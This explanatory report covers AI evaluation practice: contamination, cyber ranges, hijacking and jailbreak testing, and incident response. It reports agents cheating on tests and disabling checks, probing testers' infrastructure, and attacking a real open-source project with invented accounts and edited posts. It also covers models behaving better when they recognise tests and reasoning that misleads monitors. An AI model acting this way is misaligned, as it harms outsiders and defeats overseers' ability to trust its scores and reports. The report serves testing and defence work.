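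A model's training data may include the benchmark, a problem that testers call contamination. The model may have memorized particular answers or only trained on very similar questions, but either way its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on enormous collections of web pages, and people post benchmark questions and solutions online. For example, the software projects used in SWE-Bench Verified have published the fixes for its problems.

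The scores in the table are a possible sign of contamination, but they don't prove it. GLM-5.2 was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 36 points behind on the private PortBench, as one would expect if GLM-5.2 had seen more of the public test. But GPT-5.5 may also be better at rewriting a whole tool, which is a different skill from fixing a fault. The comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't show the same pattern. If the scores are treated as success rates, Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests.

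A better check for contamination is to write new tasks that are as hard as the public ones. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a public benchmark and 65% on 200 fresh questions in the same style. The fresh questions might be harder, so the testers also try an old model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. It scores 40% on the public questions and 38% on the fresh ones. The fresh questions seem to be only about 2 points harder, so contamination probably explains most of the new model's 15-point drop.

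OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench. Its GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws discovered in the previous three months. Contamination may explain part of this gap, since people write about old flaws and how to exploit them, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the 39% is a better guide to how the model would perform against newly discovered flaws.

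GPT-6 Astra's 100% is not comparable to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, because the scores come from different versions of the test. According to MindFort, a security company, the version GPT-6 Astra took has 20 flaws and requires the model to take full control of the browser's code. CAISI's version has 41 flaws and gives partial credit.

NIST has begun to offer another remedy, which is to hide the test data from developers. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from the institute, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) calls it a "sequestered testbed", meaning that volunteers submit models for testing on unseen data. NIST uses the same data, measures and scoring for everyone. The first three tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program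 to Evaluate AI Model Performance* says that testing will continue in four phases.

AITE doesn't yet cover hacking or weapons, so it can't replace the institute's tests. Keeping the test data secret would work for those tests too, but the data doesn't stay useful forever. If developers can submit a model every week and see its score, they can gradually learn which changes raise the score, even though they never see a question. An organizer can limit this by restricting the number of submissions and replacing some of the data every year.

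### How tests wear out

Even a secret test becomes less useful once the best models solve nearly everything in it. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all five models scored at least 95% on all three mathematics tests, so these tests can show that a model is good at competition mathematics but not which of the five is best.

The same is happening in hacking. Irregular, the company that worked with the British institute on token budgets, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 100% of its tasks in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection, so the evasion tasks still have plenty of room to measure improvement.

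One example came from the British institute on December 1, 2026. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks for a model to attack. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in.

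Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

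Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. A real company's security staff might have noticed the attack and stopped it in that time. The result is still alarming, because many small companies have nobody watching their networks at night.

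Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave some uncertainty about a model's true success rate. A model that succeeds only 80% of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). Many more runs would reduce this uncertainty, but testers would need a harder range to find out how difficult a network these models could break into.

Building a cyber range takes months, and the next model may solve it in its first week. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests some ways to get more use from each range. Testers can score the separate stages of an attack to see progress before the first complete success. Once every model succeeds, they can keep recording time and cost, since a $5 break-in is a different threat from a $5,000 one. They can also add human or AI defenders and strengthen them as the attackers improve.

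A range that the best closed models can already solve is still useful for testing models that are some months behind. GPT-6 Astra was already available for testing in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one of them could solve Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. The institute could test each new open-weight model on the range to see when this happens. The date matters because a criminal who downloads such a model can run it without filters or an account that anyone could ban.

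## When a model cheats, notices the test or acts outside it

A capable agent can get a high score in a way the test's designers never intended. It can also behave better than usual because it recognizes that it is being tested, or go outside the test and act on strangers' computers. All three happened in 2026, and the third put people who had never heard of the test at risk.

### Cheating

A hacking puzzle usually hides a string of characters, called a flag, which an agent submits to prove that it broke in. If the puzzle comes from an old competition, an agent with internet access can often look up the flag, and the grading program will accept it.

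In 2025 CAISI searched the transcripts of its past tests for cases like this. It built a tool in which AI models read these step-by-step logs of what an agent did and flagged suspicious solutions. People then checked every successful case before CAISI reported it. NIST published the results in a post in late 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* counts a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what the testers meant to measure and how they built the task, even if the model broke no stated rule. This definition suits a measurement agency because the score is wrong either way.

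| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found flags or solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off a check so that the code passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

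If those runs counted as failures, the average score would fall by nearly 5 percentage points on CVE-Bench and by less than half a point on the other two. But the averages don't show which models cheated. According to CAISI, all five cases of gaming the grader on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini. It had tried 498 tasks, so this kind of cheating added 1 point to its score and nothing to the other four models' scores, a difference large enough to reverse a close ranking.

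The CVE-Bench cases are harder to classify. In one, a model was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with data instead. A hospital whose server went down would be affected the same way by either method, so the run shows a real ability to cause harm, though not the skill the benchmark measures.

Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's logs, but attempts were common. Every model tried to guess a flag on Cybench at least once, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. The published percentages are minimums because the tool may have missed some cases. The data company Scale AI found a larger effect. According to NIST's *Background* page for the post, models' performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

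The British institute, AISI, published a similar study in July 2026. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI used an AI monitor to review five models' hacking tests, with 475 runs per model. All five attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The 6.3-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably too large to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2 points if the runs were independent. The order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

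These figures count attempts, so they don't mean that 8–14% of the successes were false. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes any capability result, and that to its knowledge no successful cheating has got past this check. Reading transcripts takes time that testers may not have before a launch. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

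More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests. An earlier study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic found that they generally did, but it used impossible tasks, so cheating was the only way to score. AISI thinks a model's cheating rate depends on its training as well as its ability, which would mean developers can reduce the problem.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but the models often cheated without mentioning it there. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

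AISI had set up one of its tests wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

### The British incident of July 2026

On July 28, a week after AISI published that study, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project.

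According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. It gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

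In the most serious case, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It tried to do this by proposing a change containing malicious code to a real software project. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts.

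The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun acting against outsiders on July 25, three days before AISI knew.

AISI identified several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. This explains only part of the behavior, because agents also targeted outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live.

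AISI had deliberately left the internet open, and no agent had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the tester's other computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a set-up error connected Claude models to the real internet and the models got into real companies' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

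### What the follow-up found

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have made an honest mistake. An agent in a practice network could reasonably assume that the testers had invented everyone it met. If that mistake fully explained the attacks, evidence that the people were real should have stopped them.

AISI published a test of this idea in October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where another program generated the internet's responses. Separately,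 they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An operator would also normally put that order in the agent's instructions, where the agent might be more likely to follow it than in a summary.

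Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the question, since only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a tester who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have missed the problem, because the model gave the right answers.

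The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model adopts a conclusion because it lets the model continue. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. The researchers found that the model made many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly bad ones that the maintainer was real.

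This kind of reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic had already noted this problem in analyzing a separate incident of its own, involving Mythos 5. The monitor that reviews its transcripts afterward would probably not have flagged the model's behavior, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

### When a model recognizes a test

The follow-up experiments were simulations, and a model may behave differently if it notices this. GPT-6 Astra noticed so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of these results. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but after reading its reasoning, the researchers think part of the improvement may come from the model suspecting that its conduct was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree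 about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognized the test.

Both may have contributed. Better training should carry over at least partly to ordinary use, but good behavior that depends on noticing a test may disappear when a customer gives the model a real job.

Suppose a model harms outsiders in 2% of the runs it believes are real, never does so when it recognizes a test, and recognizes nine tests out of ten. In 500 test runs, it will believe only about 50 are real. The chance that it behaves well in all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the testers could easily see no harm in any run. If so, they would conclude from the rule of thumb for rare behavior (3 divided by the number of runs) that the true rate is at most 0.6%. But only the 50 unrecognized runs are informative, and they show only that the rate is at most 6%.

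In practice, testers can't identify those 50 runs with confidence, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. They can at least report how often the model mentioned a test, and how it behaved in runs with and without such a mention.

Disguising a test well is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Even a perfectly disguised test could miss sabotage. When AISI reported encouraging results from tests for sabotage, it acknowledged that a sophisticated model might sabotage its users' work only when it was confident of succeeding, and that the tests might not create such an opportunity.

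Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. A model that thinks it is playing a hacking game may attack more freely because it expects no victims. Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 called its real targets simulated, and some models say that they are in a simulation during ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real, though developers may be tempted to dismiss it. On that view, the findings in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) should count against the model. In those pre-release tests, it attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

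### The American practices for incidents

In October 2026, CAISSI issued advice on such incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The advice is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

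The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's stated or implied limits. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the agent thought its victims were real, or that AISI had never told its agents to leave outsiders alone. An agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions isn't covered, because somebody did instruct it. The document also defines near-misses, which can reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt.

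Several of the practices address what went wrong in Britain. Testers should limit an agent's internet access to a strict list of approved sites where they can, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway. That would probably have helped most, but Mythos 5 did much of its damage on GitHub, a site that programmers also use to download tools. If testers approve GitHub for downloads, they also have to stop the agent from opening accounts and posting there.

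Testers should also tell agents plainly what is off limits. This takes almost no effort, but the three attacks after "DO NOT ATTACK" show that it can't be the only barrier. The document advises testers to assume, when designing security, that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. It also recommends using each computer for only one run, holding staff drills and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. A maintainer who receives a suspicious contribution could then alert the laboratory before its own staff notice anything.

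Under the practices, each organization should score the severity of incidents, but a common scale is left to future work. Until there is one, one laboratory could call an event a minor lapse while another calls the same event a serious breach. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists more unfinished work, including an update of the agency's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

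### What testers should do and report

Testers first need to read the transcripts. An agent test can produce thousands of them, some dozens of pages long, so testers need AI to help. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flag too much, then having people sort the real cases from the false alarms. The AI reviewers did better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to look for, and combining several reviewers reduced the effect of individual mistakes. Review can also reveal problems that make a score too low, such as the refusals and faulty tools AISI found when it examined 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

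Transcript review works best on kinds of cheating that testers already know about, and it covers only the transcripts they think to check. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests and found three of its four incidents. It had overlooked another set of tests with internet access, which contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Testers should report which transcripts they searched and how many of the known cases their tool caught. If the tool caught 45 of 50 known cases and then finds 27 new ones, the real number of new cases is probably about 30, or higher if new kinds of cheating are harder to spot.

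Once testers find cheating, they have to correct the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs but cheats in 10 of those 60. Counting the 10 as failures gives 50%, which is too low if the agent could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them gives 50 out of 90, or 56%, which is accurate only if the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the 10 again. Testers who can't do that should publish the original score and both corrections.

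Isolating agents during tests protects outsiders and keeps the agents from finding answers online. After its review, CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to let agents in hacking tests install software and visit only approved sites. These limits make scores a more reliable measure of the intended skill, but the scores may understate the danger because a real attacker can use the whole internet. Models may also recognize a test more easily if the environment is obviously sealed. Testers can restore some realism by building copies of useful websites inside the sandbox.

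Stop rules limit the harm when isolation fails. Before a run begins, testers should decide which actions will end it, who or what can stop it, and what they must fix before they resume. AISI is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. After a run is stopped, testers don't know whether the agent would have completed the task. If they leave stopped runs out of their results, a model that often attacks outsiders will look better behaved than it is, so they should report every stopped run and the reason for it.

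Disclosure lets other people find the faults in a test, though it can't repair them. After users discovered that agents could look up future fixes in SWE-bench Verified, outsiders used published transcripts to work out how much this had affected the rankings. Testers who keep their tasks secret can still publish a sample, along with their settings and review methods. AISI disclosed its own mistakes as well as the models' behavior, notified GitHub and others affected, and arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. The American institute recommends public reporting in the last of its ten practices but keeps most of its own test results private. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often agents cheated in those tests, or whether any agent acted outside a test.

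## Testing safeguards and resistance to hijacking

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it can do, and therefore how much damage to expect if the safeguards fail. Testing it with them on shows what customers and criminals can get from it and how hard the safeguards are to defeat. A release decision needs both results. Suppose 1,000 criminals want a model to break into a company's network. Model A succeeds in 60% of the attacks it attempts, but its safeguards block 99% of the criminals, so about 6 get in. Model B succeeds in only 10% but helps everyone who asks, so about 100 get in. Model A is safer until somebody posts a reliable way around its safeguards online, after which about 600 criminals could get in.

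In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the safeguard and hijacking tests on the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on. It tested the Chinese open-weight models without adding filters, because someone who downloads one gets none. A company that builds a product on GLM-5.2 could add its own filters, and the product might then do better than the model did in CAISI's tests.

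### Agent hijacking

Unlike ordinary misuse, where the user is the attacker, agent hijacking is an attack on the user by somebody else, who puts instructions where the agent will read them. For example, a lawyer asks an agent to summarize her email, and one email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send him her client files. If the agent sends them, the stranger has hijacked it.

Agents are vulnerable because the developer's instructions and outside material typically reach the model as one stream of text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as the latest form of an old computer security problem, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A human assistant would know that a stranger's message doesn't carry an employer's authority, but a model has to learn this in training and doesn't always apply it.

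CAISI's private benchmark for this problem, HijackEval, puts an agent in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar events and documents. It hides an attack in one of these three types of material, and the attacker has one of four goals, which makes 12 combinations. CAISI then checks whether the agent did all or part of what the attacker wanted.

For each model and each combination, CAISI first tries 31 attacks that are available online and picks the one that works best. It then uses that attack on new scenarios and reports the result from those. Choosing the best attack makes sense because an attacker needs only one that works. If 30 attacks always failed and one always succeeded, the average success rate would be 3%, but an attacker who knew which one worked would succeed every time.

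The fresh scenarios keep luck from inflating the result, just as separate tasks do when testers choose a prompt. If all 31 attacks truly succeeded 10% of the time and testers tried each on 20 scenarios, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one attack appeared to succeed at least 25% of the time. Separate data also makes the test more like a real attack, since attackers can practice on their own agent before they attack someone else's.

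### Attacks that adapt to the model

A model can resist every public attack and still be easy to hijack, because its developer may have trained it to resist those attacks. In January 2025, the institute published results from testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a free set of hijacking tests from the university ETH Zurich. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and office-chat settings, which they weren't designed for.

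Human red teams are slow and expensive, so CAISI built a program that searches for strong attacks on each model. It tries one attack after another and records how the best success rate so far rises with the number of attempts. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the search covered only one combination of attacker goal and route, with five separate runs. It tested that combination more thoroughly than the public attacks did, but left out the other 11 combinations.

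Attackers can also repeat an attack that has failed. CAISI tried each of five attacker tasks 25 times in AgentDojo, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Some cases must have been much harder than others, because practically all of the attacks would have succeeded within 25 tries if every try had an independent 57% chance of success.

Testers should report which attacks succeed, because the harm varies so much. An agent that sends a harmless email to a stranger does little damage, but one that runs a stranger's program may give that stranger control of the whole computer. In CAISI's experiment, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but that average doesn't show that the agent often ran the malicious program and rarely carried out the most elaborate theft of files.

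A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan produced a much wider range of attacks. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable ones weren't consistently more secure. Attacks that worked on the most secure models were especially likely to work on less secure ones, but the reverse wasn't true. Testers with little time should therefore start with attacks that have already worked on a highly secure model.

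### The DeepSeek evaluation

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks covered general ability as well as security.

Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

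A buyer can't tell from the ratio of 12 how often hijacking succeeds, since 12% against 1% gives the same ratio as 60% against 5%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the actual rates for one task. R1 tried to send a user's two-factor login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, and the American models did so in 4%. Even the 4% rate should worry a bank, because if 25 strangers each plant one such attack and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 64%.

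Ticong also reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendors' services. That can only be true of the open-weight models, since developers of closed models don't release their weights. DeepSeek's own service might have done better if it had extra filters.

### GLM-5.2: hard to hijack, willing to build attacks

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than its Chinese predecessors, but its safeguards had a large gap. CAISI found the following:

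| Test | What CAISI measured | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public hijacking attacks | Success rate of the best of 31 attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Automated hijacking attacks | Success rate as the program tried more attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |
| 30 malicious hacking requests | Share the model fully complied with, before and after the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most requests in both cases |
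| 10 exploit-development tasks | Number of messages, up to 300, before a refusal or block | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | How often the model answered, and in how much detail | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

The two hacking results are compatible because the requests were different. Each of the 30 requests stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. In the exploit-development tasks, taken from ExploitBench, the model had to build a working attack on a software flaw, but the tasks had no openly criminal purpose. A company's security staff might request the same thing to find out how dangerous a flaw is. GLM-5.2 therefore refuses most hacking requests that state a criminal purpose, but it may help criminals who don't reveal theirs.

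A developer can't easily fix this by refusing all such work, because that would turn away defenders too. It can check who its customers are and give only some of them full access, but that stops working once anyone can download the model.

Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). The result makes frequent refusals unlikely but doesn't rule out occasional ones. UK AISI and CAISI reported a similar weakness in another Chinese model, Kimi K3, later that month. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network.

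A jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nonsense, so CAISI counted relevant keywords in each answer as well as refusals. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so some answers that looked like safeguard failures would have been of little use to an attacker. Keywords don't show whether an answer is right, and the biology test didn't measure accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer still counted against the model.

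### What the developers repaired

Safeguard tests are most useful when the developer can fix what they reveal. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI, the flaws could in some circumstances have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because the product's other defenses would stop them. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. Testers who had examined the software and the model separately could have judged the flaws harmless, so a team testing an agent needs people who know both fields.

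The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained some of its filters. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. They also set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and closed the account.

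Anthropic patched several weaknesses that government testers found in its classifiers. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. Restructuring takes more effort, but blocking a single attack may leave similar ones working.

CAISI (2025) cited the companies' accounts as evidence of "concrete security improvements". CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, however, reported some experts' concern that governments and companies were giving safety a lower priority. It also quoted a New York University researcher who had found commercial models increasingly hard to jailbreak.

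Neither company's account gives success rates from before and after the repairs, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards improved. Testers could measure this by repeating the old attacks and then looking for new ones for as many hours as they did the first time. The search for new attacks matters more, since a developer can block the old ones without making the system much safer.

### What a failed attack leaves open

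Even if 31 attacks fail, the next one may still work. The rule of thumb for rare behavior (3 divided by the number of runs) doesn't help here, because it assumes future cases will resemble those in the test, and attackers look for cases that don't.

Test results are more useful if they include how much effort an attack took. For example, testers might report that four experts with access to the filters' scores needed 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak. A developer could compare that with the skill and time of the attackers it wants to stop. Testers should report their hours even if they find nothing. The British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025 and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex (2025). Testers who find no jailbreak would therefore probably find one with more effort.

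Users can also download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains. CAISI tested only misuse through prompts, not versions with the refusals removed, so it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse such a model. Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights should therefore put little trust in its refusals and assess what it can do without them.

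Resistance to hijacking remains more useful than safeguards after a model's weights are public, because the person running the agent wants that protection and has no reason to remove it. A company that builds an agent on GLM-5.2 can benefit from the resistance the model showed on HijackEval, although attackers can practice on their own copies for as long as they like.

### Measurement or marketing

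Skeptics may suspect that the institute's evaluations of Chinese models serve American companies' commercial interests, because its parent department promotes American AI. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave them more reason for suspicion when he presented the DeepSeek results. CAISI quoted him as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The evaluation also combined security tests with sales arguments and politics. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the evaluation found GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. It also found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers on a set of politically sensitive questions.

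American developers have published similar findings about their Chinese rivals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai.

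CAISI has published enough for others to check part of its work, which counts against this suspicion. The GLM-5.2 assessment explains which safeguards were on in each test, how CAISI chose the attacks and what settings it used. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the public benchmarks. The results of AISI's separate hacking tests agreed well with CAISI's. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, a result it would be unlikely to report if it only wanted to make Chinese models look bad.

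This defense is stronger for the capability results than for the safeguard results. HijackEval is private, as are CAISI's sets of malicious hacking requests and biology questions, and the British comparison covered hacking ability, not refusals or hijacking. CAISI has good reason to keep effective attacks and dangerous questions secret, but it could let the British institute run the private tests on the same Chinese and American models, and both institutes could publish their scores.

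## From scores to claims

GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. A drug company wants to know how the model will do on its own chemistry problems, and an official may want to know how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Both want a claim about more than those 198 questions, and that claim can be wrong even if the score is right.

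### The exam and the questions it stands for

The institute helped write a guide to this problem, NIST AI 800-3, which came out in February 2026. In the guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should spell out the statistical assumptions behind a benchmark result. Testers often report a single accuracy figure without saying what it measures. NIST's *New Report* explains that the figure could be benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the much larger class of similar questions.

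Generalized accuracy is less certain because it depends on which questions happened to get into the benchmark. A small example shows how much less. A benchmark has 100 questions. A model always gets 60 of them right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time, so its average is 70%. Two kinds of variation affect the result. The model's chance of success differs from question to question (a variance of 0.16), and its answers to the same question differ from one attempt to the next (an average variance of 0.05). The standard errors are:

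benchmark accuracy: √(0.05 ÷ attempts ÷ questions)

generalized accuracy: √((0.16 + 0.05 ÷ attempts) ÷ questions)

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. Testers who calculate intervals in this way for many benchmarks should find that about 95% of the intervals contain the true value. For this model, the intervals are:

| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
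|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one attempt each | 70% ± 4.4 | 70% ± 9.0 |
| 100 questions, ten attempts each | 70% ± 1.4 | 70% ± 8.0 |
| 400 similar questions, one attempt each | 70% ± 2.2 | 70% ± 4.5 |

Asking a model each of 100 questions ten times shows precisely how well it does on those questions, but barely improves the estimate of how well it would do on similar ones. Adding 300 questions and asking each question once halves the uncertainty in that estimate, and takes 400 answers instead of 1,000. A tester with money left over should usually spend it on more questions before more attempts, unless the purpose is to find out how consistent the model is.

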